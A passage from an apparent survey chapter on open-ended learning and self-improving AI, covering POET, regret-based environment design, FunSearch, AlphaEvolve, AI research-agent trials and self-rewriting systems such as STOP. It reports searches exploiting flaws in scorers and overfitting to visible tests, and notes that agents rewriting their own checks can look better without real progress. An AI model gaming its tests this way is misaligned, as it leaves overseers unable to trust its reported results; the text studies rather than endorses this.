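Suppose agents A, B and C score 280, 150 and 90 on one course, and 260, 170 and 100 on another that looks different. The ranking is the same, so the program doesn't treat the second course as new. On a third course they score 90, 150 and 280. The program converts the ranks into numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, which gives (0.5, 0, −0.5) for the first two courses and (−0.5, 0, 0.5) for the third. The distance between these two vectors is √2, or about 1.4. This measure requires no knowledge of obstacle courses, but on the old encoding it took 82% more computation than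 the hand-written measure to get equally good results.

The team also proposed measuring progress by the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS). A course counts if it was neither too easy nor too hard for all the agents the run had produced when the course appeared, and if some agent later solved it.

The new system ran for 60,000 iterations, about 12 days on 750 cores, and the team repeated the run five times. Its count rose almost in a straight line, slowing slightly after 30,000 iterations, while the count for the original POET with the old encoding flattened after about 20,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the old encoding, which could describe only a few kinds of regular obstacle and gradually ran out of new ones. They attribute the new system's later slowdown to computation, because harder courses need more training before they qualify to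 produce offspring.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding, because the new system also had a new novelty measure and a stricter rule for transfers. Another weakness of ANNECS is that it counts every solved course equally, however much skill it took.

A separate test gives better evidence that skill was growing. The team picked 15 courses from early, middle and late in the five runs and tried to solve them with two standard training algorithms. Each algorithm was used both directly and with a curriculum that changed flat ground into the target landscape in 50 small steps. Both approaches solved some of the early courses but did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones.

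Wang and colleagues expect even the new curve to flatten eventually, because a two-legged walker can physically cross only a limited range of landscapes. They attribute this limit to the obstacle-course world and call the algorithm itself "arguably unbounded". Confirming that would require running the algorithm in a much richer world.

### When the learner is the limit

An agent may also become unable to learn the environments the generator produces. In *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) reran Enhanced POET with 20 active courses instead of 40, and it began solving new courses more slowly after about 13,000 iterations. They attribute this to the fixed size of the agents' neural networks. Their version lets the networks add neurons and connections over time, and the best variant kept solving new courses at a steady rate.

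One result supports their explanation. Agents with two layers of 20 neurons solved far fewer courses than agents with two layers of 40. But the best variant usually had fewer neurons than the fixed networks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the fixed networks were too small. That variant also used a different training algorithm and more trials, and either could explain its advantage. There were only two runs of each method, because a single run took between 50,000 and 200,000 processor-hours.

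### Choosing tasks by regret

POET's minimal criterion depends on score limits that people chose for one kind of walker. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed a rule that should work for any task. It uses regret, the gap between the best possible score on a task and the score the agent gets:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta)=U(\pi^*_\theta,\theta)-U(\pi,\theta)$$

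Here π is the agent's policy (how it chooses actions), θ is the list of settings that defines the task, *U* is the expected score, and π*_θ is the best policy for that task.

Nobody knows the best possible score in advance, so the PAIRED method trains a second agent and uses its score instead. The generator's reward is the second agent's score minus the learner's. The table gives hypothetical scores in four mazes, where solving a maze sooner earns a higher score.

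| Maze | Learner | Second agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| One wall in the way | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Long winding maze | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Goal completely walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator rewarded for low learner scores could settle on the last maze, which is impossible. That maze has zero regret, so a generator rewarded for regret favours the maze with a single wall, the easiest one the learner fails. Once the learner masters it, the long maze has the highest regret, so the difficulty rises.

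Dennis and colleagues also prove that if training reaches an equilibrium, in which neither the learner nor the generator and second agent together can gain by changing strategy, the learner's worst regret across all tasks is as small as possible. If every success scores between 0.6 and 1, every failure scores 0, and some policy can solve every solvable task, that policy's regret never exceeds 0.4. Any policy that fails a solvable task has a regret of at least 0.6 on it, so a learner with the smallest worst-case regret must solve every solvable task.

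Researchers still build on this result, and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) restates it with its conditions. But the guarantee covers only the tasks that the generator's settings can describe. For example, a learner that solves every possible maze of a given size has met the guarantee and has no room left to improve on those tasks.

On two difficult mazes that people had designed and the agents had never seen, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained on random mazes solved neither. Agents trained by a generator that was trained only to lower their scores succeeded in 10% and 0%.

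*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) describes ACCEL, which replaces PAIRED's trained generator with evolution. ACCEL keeps a store of tasks with high estimated regret, trains an agent on them, makes a few random edits to each, and keeps an edited task if its regret is also high. It estimates regret from the agent's own errors in predicting its rewards, so it needs no second agent. Starting from empty rooms, it produced mazes with more walls and longer routes than the other methods. On mazes 51 squares wide, far larger than any in training, its agents succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for the next best method.

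ACCEL also used POET's obstacle courses. Over 50,000 training updates, a growing share of its stored courses were extremely challenging, although it had no novelty bonus and trained one agent instead of a population. POET needed transfer because each of its agents practised on only one course, whereas an agent that practises on all of them brings its skills from one course to the next. The trade-off is that ACCEL's agent was less reliable than POET's agents on the hardest courses. It solved 12% of randomly drawn extremely challenging courses, compared with 1% and 2% for two rival methods.

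ACCEL used far fewer simulated steps than POET. The ACCEL paper gives the share as under 0.5% in one place and under 0.05% in another. POET's settings of 25,200 iterations, 20 agents, 512 trials per agent and up to 2,000 steps per trial come to as many as 516 billion steps. ACCEL's 2.07 billion are 0.4% of that, which fits the higher figure. ACCEL's courses were still generated from five to eight numbers, so it faces the same eventual limit as the original POET.

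### Why regret can stall

Regret-based training can also stop improving the agent too early. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows that once the agent's regret on every task is within the lowest achievable bound, the generator keeps choosing tasks on which regret can't fall any further. For example, a goal might be behind one of two identical doors, with only one attempt allowed. An agent that knew the right door would always score 1, but a real agent can only guess and averages 0.5, so its regret stays at 0.5 however long it trains. If a set of ordinary mazes has a regret of 0.3, the generator will ignore them in favour of the doors, even though the agent could still improve on the mazes. In the paper's experiments, learning did stagnate in this way, while agents trained with the refined method kept learning.

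A more practical problem is that regret is very hard to estimate. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that the usual estimates track how often the agent succeeds instead of its regret, so much of the training went to tasks the agent had already mastered. They got better results in several environments with the simpler rule of training on tasks that the agent solves sometimes but not always. If the success rate is *p*, a natural score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for a task the agent solves half the time, 0.09 at 90%, and 0 for a task it always solves or always fails. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses a learnability score of this kind.

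In both cases, the rule that picks the tasks causes the plateau. Such a rule can stop progress even when the generator could describe many useful tasks that the agent could learn.

### XLand

DeepMind tested generated tasks on a far larger scale in XLand, a simulated 3D world. In 2021, it trained a single agent on 700,000 games, some for one player and some for several. Nasir and colleagues report that the agent could then play games it had never seen without further training. DeepMind said the agent scored some reward in every test level that a person could solve. That breadth is impressive, though scoring some reward is much easier than playing well.

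DeepMind reported that the successor, AdA, could work out unfamiliar tasks about as quickly as people do. Yet AdA's novelty began to plateau after about a month, despite its billions of task variants. Evidently a huge number of tasks isn't enough, perhaps because most of them differ in ways that require no new skill. The limit could equally have been in the agent's network, and we can't determine which explanation is right from the plateau alone.

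### Language models that judge and write tasks

A task can be new and learnable but pointless. A generator could ask a robot to fetch a block from one metre away, then from 1.1 metres, then from 1.2, and never run out. In 2023, a team including Clune, Lehman and Stanley proposed OMNI, which uses a language model to filter out such tasks. OMNI first finds tasks on which the agent is making progress, then asks the language model which of them people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do. The team calls the language model a "model of interestingness", and it does much the same job as Picbreeder's visitors.

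OMNI-EPIC, which followed in 2024, has the language model write the tasks as well. The model is given earlier tasks from an archive, describes a new one in words, and writes the code for the simulated world and the reward. Another query to a model checks whether the task is interestingly new, and an agent then trains on it. Code can describe any task that a computer can simulate, so the representation space (everything the encoding can express) is no longer the obvious bottleneck.

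The remaining limits are the model's judgment, the agent's ability to learn and the compute needed for training. In its longest demonstration, OMNI-EPIC generated tasks without training agents on them and assumed that each task would be learned. The run is evidence that the model can keep inventing varied tasks, but little evidence of whether an agent could keep learning them.

### Generated worlds in 2025 and 2026

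More recent systems use language models on both sides. In *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), models write both the environments and the agents' policies as Python programs. The two sides play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Environments expose weaknesses in the policies, and new policies fix them. Sygkounas and colleagues report that both became more complex and present this as a sign of the potential for open-ended learning. In any game like this, the surest way to defeat the agent is to set an impossible task, which is the problem that regret was meant to solve. Such systems therefore need some way to check that the environments can be solved.

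*SimWorld Studio* (2026) uses a coding agent to build 3D scenes in which another agent learns to act. The coding agent's model weights stay fixed, but the agent adjusts its scenes each round based on the learner's performance. This adaptive training beat training in fixed environments, an advantage POET had also shown in a much simpler world.

*GenEnv* (2025) also trains the generator, which learns to write tasks that a language-model agent solves at a chosen rate. If that rate is 50%, an ideal generator would make the tasks harder as fast as the agent improves, so the agent's success rate during training would stay at 50% even if the agent were improving quickly. Measuring progress therefore requires a separate test with fixed tasks, on which a capable enough agent will eventually get a perfect score.

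The same approach has spread to practical work. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes systems that write research questions with checkable answers, turn an agent's failed attempts at using software into new exercises, and build code-repair tasks from records of earlier repairs. Another survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), describes a gradual, ongoing shift from fixed environments to ones that adapt to the agent.

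Some of these systems also generate the programs that check whether the agent has succeeded, and RLAnything rewrites the tasks, the agent and the reward together. This removes a limit that people would otherwise set by hand, but it makes progress harder to verify, because an agent can appear to improve when the tests have only become easier to pass. Success is easier to check in POET, where a walker either crosses the gap or falls in.

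## Experiments with language models as the source of new ideas

POET makes new obstacle courses by randomly changing the numbers that describe them, and most evolutionary methods change their solutions in the same way. This works for numbers, because a course with a slightly wider gap is still usable. It works badly for computer programs, because changing a random character in a Python program usually stops it from running. Researchers who evolved programs therefore used to write a list of permitted changes for each problem, which required some idea of what a good solution would look like.

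A large language model can propose the changes instead. Because it is trained on a vast amount of human code, its programs usually run and often use techniques that programmers have found useful. But a model suggests some ideas far more often than others, so a search can go on for a long time without trying ideas the model rarely suggests. This may have happened in the Core War experiments.

### FunSearch

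*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that combines a language model, whose weights stay fixed, with an automatic scorer. Its best-known result concerns the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points with no three in a line. The points lie on a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, and lines that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. In two dimensions the grid has nine points and the largest such set has four. In eight dimensions it has 6,561 points, and nobody knows the size of the largest set.

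FunSearch looks for a program that builds the set:

1. A person writes the scorer, which checks a set and counts its points, and a skeleton program, which adds points one at a time in order of priority and skips any that would complete a line. Only the function that assigns the priorities will change.
2. The program database, which is the system's archive, picks two earlier priority functions, favouring high scores and short code.
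3. The system puts both in a prompt, the worse one first. It labels them version 0 and version 1 and adds an empty version 2.
4. The model writes version 2.
5. The scorer runs the new program. It discards programs that crash, take too long or break the rules, and stores the rest in the database.
6. The process returns to step 2.

The database consists of separate populations called islands, so one early success can't take over the whole search. Every four hours the system empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with a copy of the best program from a surviving island. Within an island, it groups programs that get the same scores on all the test inputs and picks group *i*, with overall score *s*ᵢ, with probability

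$$P_i=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

The temperature *T* controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. If two groups score 8 and 10, the better one has a 73% chance of being chosen when *T* is 2 and an 88% chance when *T* is 1. *T* falls as an island fills up and then jumps back, so the search alternates between trying many programs and concentrating on the best.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. Only 4 of 140 runs found it. On a related problem, the researchers read one of the evolved programs and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates alike. They decided to restrict the search to solutions with this symmetry and got a better result. That result helped raise the lower bound on the growth rate of the largest cap sets with dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2202. The best upper bound is 2.756, so most of the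 gap remains.

The method also worked on a practical problem, packing items that arrive one at a time into as few bins as possible. On simulated data with 100,000 items, the evolved rule used 0.03% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for the common rule of choosing the fullest bin with enough room.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the model used little knowledge of the problems. They see it as a source of varied, working programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea, with selection keeping the better ones. They say the method suits problems with a fast scorer, a score that registers small improvements, and a skeleton with one part left to evolve. They exclude theorem proving because it is unclear how to give useful partial credit to an unfinished proof.

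### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a more general successor to FunSearch. It evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines. It also uses stronger models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro) and needs thousands of samples, compared with millions from FunSearch's small model. The loop is otherwise similar. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes the scorer. The system builds a prompt from earlier programs and their results, the model proposes edits, and the scorer tests each new program on easy cases before harder ones. The program database combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites.

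For many of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for a solution. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best solution found so far, so one slow call to a language model could lead to millions of fast attempts. The final answer often came from a series of programs, in which early ones made large gains and later ones made fine adjustments.

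The most famous result concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the computation in modern AI. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven instead of eight, and using it twice reduces the 4×4 case to 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Earlier methods with fewer than 49 don't work when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix, but this one does. Applied five times over to 1,024×1,024 matrices, it takes about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method, since (48/49)⁵ is about 0.90.

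| Matrices multiplied | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 23 | 23 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 93 | 90 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 93 | 93 |

AlphaEvolve improved on the lowest known number of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes. One set of improvements to its search program took 15 successive mutations, as one would expect if stepping stones matter. Novikov and colleagues tested this directly by giving the model the same starting program every time instead of building on earlier results. The search then did worse on both matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem. It also did worse with only a small model or without the background information in the prompt.

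The team then tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Some gains were small. In 11 dimensions, it arranged 593 spheres to touch a central one, where the record had been 592. On a problem posed by Paul Erdős, it lowered a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Many of the matched results are probably already the best possible.

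AlphaEvolve also improved Google's own systems:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centres, which would otherwise go unused.
- Code for matrix multiplication used in training Gemini became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.
- Code for attention, the central operation in most language models, became 32% faster in one configuration.
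- A circuit in a forthcoming Google chip lost some unnecessary bits, although other design software independently caught the same waste.

AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models, so the reduction in training time is an example of a model helping to train its successors. But the reduction is only 1%, or one day of a 100-day run, and a one-time gain like that does not compound.

Mario Krenn, a physicist outside Google who leads a research group on AI scientists, called the paper "quite spectacular" in Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. The mathematical results are good evidence of novelty, because anyone can check that 48 multiplications give the right answer and that nobody had published the method before. They are weaker evidence of open-ended search, because people chose every problem and wrote every scorer, and each problem has a best possible answer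 at which a search must stop.

### Where these searches stall

In a larger test, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and reported the failures as well as the successes (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, November 2025). AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most problems, improved several, and fell short on others. The search worked best where the score rose smoothly as solutions got better. In arranging cylinders so that they all touch each other, for example, scoring the distances between cylinders worked better than counting those that touched, presumably because a count gives no credit for a near miss.

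The search also exploited mistakes in the scorers. If a problem requires a function to be positive everywhere but the scorer checks it at only 1,000 points, a search that optimises hard enough may produce a function that dips below zero between those points. Georgiev and colleagues saw several kinds of exploit, including solutions that took advantage of unreliable answers from cheap language models. They conclude that the scorer's design strongly affects what the system finds.

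Expert advice mattered just as much. One problem asked for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite plane of *q*² points that satisfy a certain condition about lines. On its own, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of *q* log *q* points. The team then told it that a set leaving out about *q*^1.5 points was possible. The search immediately began to find sets of roughly that kind, and eventually matched the known result. For *q* = 10,201, ignoring constants, *q* log *q* is about 94,000 and *q*^1.5 is about 1.03 million. Since nothing else had changed, the search could evidently have reached the better sets without the hint, but it had found only much worse ones.

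Georgiev and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the person using it was an expert in the problem. They think it excels at finding things that were within reach of existing mathematics but nobody had taken the time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool when a problem needs a deep new insight. They were judging one system with the models it used in 2025, and better models may change which problems it suits.

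It is hard to say how much human work went into the successes. Google DeepMind (2025) said most of the original mathematical experiments took hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working with AlphaEvolve to discover which goals and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Both accounts could be true if finding the right scorer takes much longer than writing one.

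Other groups have built open versions of AlphaEvolve's design. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, which suggests the approach does not depend on anything only Google has. The open versions also let researchers examine the search itself, since Google's own records are mostly private.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs, each of 100 iterations, of four such agents on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. They describe a "jackpot-then-flat" pattern, in which most of the budget goes to branches that contribute nothing to the final result. In the median run, only six steps led from the starting program to the best one in mathematics, and only four in programming. The median run found its best program about halfway through in programming and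 about three quarters of the way through in mathematics.

The searches also repeated themselves. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines that the search had deleted earlier. A random mutation would almost never restore a deleted line exactly, so the repetition is probably a drawback of using a model that tends to write the same code. The most common edit was to adjust numerical settings, although changes to the program's structure, its efficiency or the external software it used were more likely to raise the score.

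Scores could also rise without real progress. On the programming tasks, Pelleriti and colleagues used hidden tests to score the successive best programs from 30 runs. Two of the four systems had overfitted to the visible tests on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while another lost 1,610 although its visible score rose. Runs of 100 iterations are short compared with AlphaEvolve's thousands of samples, so they are poor evidence about whether long searches stall, but they do suggest that more iterations alone would waste a lot of computing power.

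### How alike are the ideas?

A model's habits matter more if different models share them. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made the best-known case that they do, and many later papers repeat it. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites the paper as evidence that ideas from language models cluster in narrow regions, a problem that adding more agents may not solve.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the evidence is weaker than it looks. The original study's main example was that answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into just two clusters, which their re-analysis contradicts. They also object that the study compared the similarity of answers to one prompt with that of answers to unrelated prompts. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe, whoever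 wrote them. Some excess similarity remained under a fairer comparison. They do not settle whether the hivemind is real, but they found that changing the prompt reliably produces more varied answers, whereas the original study had said that the solution must come from training.

Studies that compare models with people are more useful here because they show what a search would lose by replacing human ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) measured the similarity of each pair of product ideas by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. Better prompts and a variety of assigned personas made GPT-4o's ideas substantially more diverse, but people working without AI still produced the most diverse ideas. The second most diverse ideas came from having a person choose the problem and the AI propose the solution, which is similar to how people use AlphaEvolve.

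In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, summarised in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), people who had help from AI wrote stories that readers rated as more creative, but the stories were more alike. Training may make AI-generated ideas more varied. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), a small model's research proposals covered a wider range of approaches after training, and its coverage score rose from 0.738 to 0.943 out of 1. The score does not measure whether the extra ideas were any good.

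Some evidence suggests that varied ideas help research agents succeed. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites a finding by Audran-Reiss and colleagues that the diversity of an agent's ideas predicted its results on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions. This correlation could arise because stronger agents are both more inventive and better at programming. But variety itself may also contribute. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve runs using only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a cheaper one, and they suggest that the weaker model's ideas were worse on average but more varied.

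A model whose ideas are worse on average can still produce the best idea if its ideas vary more. Suppose one model's ideas score 50 on average with a standard deviation of 4, and another's score 45 with a standard deviation of 10. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 independent ideas will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which is 60 for the first model and 70 for the second. The second model is therefore the better choice when a scorer can pick out the best idea, but a researcher who has no scorer and picks an idea at random would do better on average with the first. MLE-bench has a scorer, so it rewards variety in a way that much research does not.

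### Research questions without a scorer

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on research where there is no score to raise. The study took the main question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked how to detect that a model for tabular data is facing data unlike what it was built for. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Because the papers were not public, the agent could not look up the answer, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same question.

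The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model usage, a separate budget for experiments on graphics processors, and full access to the web. They handled the engineering without help, fixing broken machines and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were sensible, and the authors said these resembled ideas they had early on themselves. But the agents' two papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The reviewers criticised the choice of data and experiments, the unclear writing, and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

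A large part of the problem was that the agents settled on a direction too early. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when the first of its three planned methods gave some positive results. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, based on small tests that could not rule them out. It then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no good approach existed. David Africa, one of the authors who reviewed the work on personas, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

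The agents had instructions to send drafts to AI reviewers, and in about fifteen rounds their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of starting again. A search like MAP-Elites would have kept several of the early hypotheses, but it would have needed a score to compare them, and no such score existed.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents, and saw most of the same failures, so the first result is less likely to be specific to one model or its scaffold. But two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach, and the agents had to submit something even if they had found nothing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are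 known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model and planned to repeat the work with newer models.

Other evidence is more favourable to AI systems as researchers. Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold in blind review. But peer review is a noisy test. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and publicise only the successes.

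The contrast with AlphaEvolve is consistent with the idea that these systems do well when a scorer ranks their attempts, and much less well when they have to choose what to pursue. The comparison isn't controlled, because the models, tasks and amounts of human guidance all differed. But when AlphaEvolve stalled, an expert's hint about what to aim for often helped more than further search, which also fits this idea.

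AI reviewers could serve as the missing scorer, and a reliable one could in principle be used to train better research agents. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human authors. But both papers were bad, so the experiments can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

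## Programs that rewrite themselves, from the Self-Taught Optimizer to the Darwin Gödel Machine

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve improve other programs but leave most of their own search process unchanged. AlphaEvolve can evolve some of the instructions in its own prompts, but in both systems the code that runs the database and chooses which programs to build on stays as the engineers wrote it. A system could also treat its own code as the program to improve. If the new version is better at improving code, the next round starts with a better improver. This process is called a self-referential loop, and it is the form of open-ended search closest to self-improving AI.

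### The Gödel machine

The strictest version of the idea is a program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) described in *Gödel Machines*. One part of the program works on a task, such as controlling a robot, and the other searches for mathematical proofs about the whole program, including the search part. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, the resources each computation uses and any known facts about its surroundings. It also has a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over its remaining lifetime. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formulas in a logical system can refer to themselves.

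The proof searcher produces candidate rewrites and looks for a proof of one kind of theorem about them:

$$u(\text{switch to the new code now}) > u(\text{keep the current code})$$

If the machine finds a proof, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. Otherwise it changes nothing.

Keeping the current code means continuing to search, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite that the search would find later. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 110, but a little more searching would lead to one worth 115 after accounting for the delay. Keeping the current code is then worth 115, so the theorem is false and the machine waits. Schmidhuber proves on this basis that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent. Unlike the lunging robot in the introduction,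 the machine cannot get stuck by taking the first improvement it finds.

The theorem doesn't establish how often the machine will find a proof. Some proofs should be easy, such as one showing that doubling a subroutine's speed is worthwhile when the rewrite takes a negligible part of the machine's life. But Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so the machine has to ignore some real improvements. With limited time and memory, it also misses every improvement whose proof is too long to find. Schmidhuber accepts both limits but argues that if nobody can prove a rewrite is useful, people can't do much with it either.

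That reply understates what people do, since engineers routinely adopt unproven improvements by trying them out. Being able to do this matters a great deal in modern AI, where almost no useful change comes with a proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider giving a coding agent a tool for running tests. The tool sounds helpful, but a tool that suits one setup may confuse an agent working in another. Proving the benefit would require axioms that predict how a language model with billions of weights will respond to the tool, and nobody has such axioms.

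Practical systems therefore replace the proof with a test. They try a rewrite on some tasks and keep it if it scores well. This gives up the guarantee, because a bad rewrite can pass by luck, the tasks may measure the wrong thing, and a series of small improvements can end at a local optimum.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built a self-referential loop of this kind around a language model. Their system rewrites its own scaffold, the code that determines what to ask the model and what to do with the answers. The model's weights never change.

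The scaffold, called an improver, takes a task's scoring function *u* (the utility), a solution *s* and a language model *L*, and returns a solution that should score higher, written *I*(*u*, *s*, *L*). People wrote the first one, a very simple program called the seed improver. It asks the model for several better versions of the solution, scores them all and returns the best.

An improver also needs a score of its own. Zelikman and colleagues use the average score of the solutions it produces over a set of tasks *D*, which they call the meta-utility:

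$$\hat u(I)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D}u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

If an improver's solutions score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on three tasks, its meta-utility is 0.6. Since an improver is a piece of code with a score, an improver can work on it like any other solution:

$$I_t=I_{t-1}(\hat u,\,I_{t-1},\,L)$$

In the first round, the seed improver receives its own source code as the solution and the meta-utility as the score. It prompts the model for better versions of that code, tries each version on the tasks, and returns the one with the highest meta-utility. In the second round, that version improves its own code in the same way. The prompt includes the improver's code and a description of how the scoring works, but not the tasks, so the model can't write an improver that only suits them.

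The main test of the Self-Taught Optimizer was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string is labelled by whether a hidden set of positions contains an odd number of ones, but some labels are wrong. A program has to predict the labels of new strings from labelled examples. The puzzle is manageable because there are only 1,024 possible sets of positions, but computer scientists believe it is intractable for long strings.

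With GPT-4 as the model, the average score on 50 new puzzles across five runs rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. The seed improver started at 61%, below the 64.2% of a simple program that kept asking GPT-4 to improve the best answer so far until its budget ran out. Individual runs did not improve at every round. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of the model's answers and to the fact that an improver that does better on the puzzles need not be better at improving itself.

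They then took one of the better improvers, after four rounds of self-improvement, and gave it five tasks it had never seen.

| Task | Starting solution | Seed improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity puzzle without wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Logic formulas (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network in two (max-cut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| String puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
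| Placing facilities at low cost | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The improver outperformed the seed on all five tasks, which is good evidence that the loop found something more general than a trick for one puzzle. The gain on the last task is very small, and the table covers only one improver, chosen because it had done well.

GPT-4 proposed many standard search strategies. The most common was to keep a list of the best attempts so far and build on those. Others improved a program one function at a time or made the model's answers less random as the budget ran down. GPT-4 also proposed genetic algorithms, though many of these would have broken the code by changing random characters. After ten rounds, one improver kept its three best solutions and reset itself when it had gone several steps without progress, in effect adding a small archive to a scaffold that began without one. Some of the strategies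 resemble methods that researchers published only after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not simply copying those publications, although the underlying search techniques are decades old.

Results were much worse with weaker models. Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop 25 times with GPT-3.5, and only three runs improved the score by at least 3%. The average score fell, and it also fell, though more gradually, with Mixtral, an open model. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed strategies such as replacing a few random strings in the code. This did little harm to the short solutions it was tested on, but it damaged the improver's own, longer code. Other improvers just returned the code they were given, and the loop stopped making progress. STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so it cannot go back to an earlier version after a bad round.

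Zelikman and colleagues write that "this is not full recursive self-improvement", because the language model stays the same. They also did not believe the scaffolds were better than those experts build by hand. STOP is best understood as showing that the loop can run, and can help for a few rounds when the model is good enough. It tested only three models, which is too few to show how good the model must be.

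### Prompts, agents and codebases

Promptbreeder (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind system, rewrites only text. Each member of its population of 50 has two task prompts, which tell a language model how to approach a question, and a mutation prompt, which tells the model how to rewrite the task prompts. The system compares two members on 100 training questions and replaces the loser with an altered copy of the winner. Sometimes it also has the model rewrite the mutation prompt, using the instruction "Please summarize and improve the following instruction". Promptbreeder is self-referential because its mutation prompts evolve along with its task prompts.

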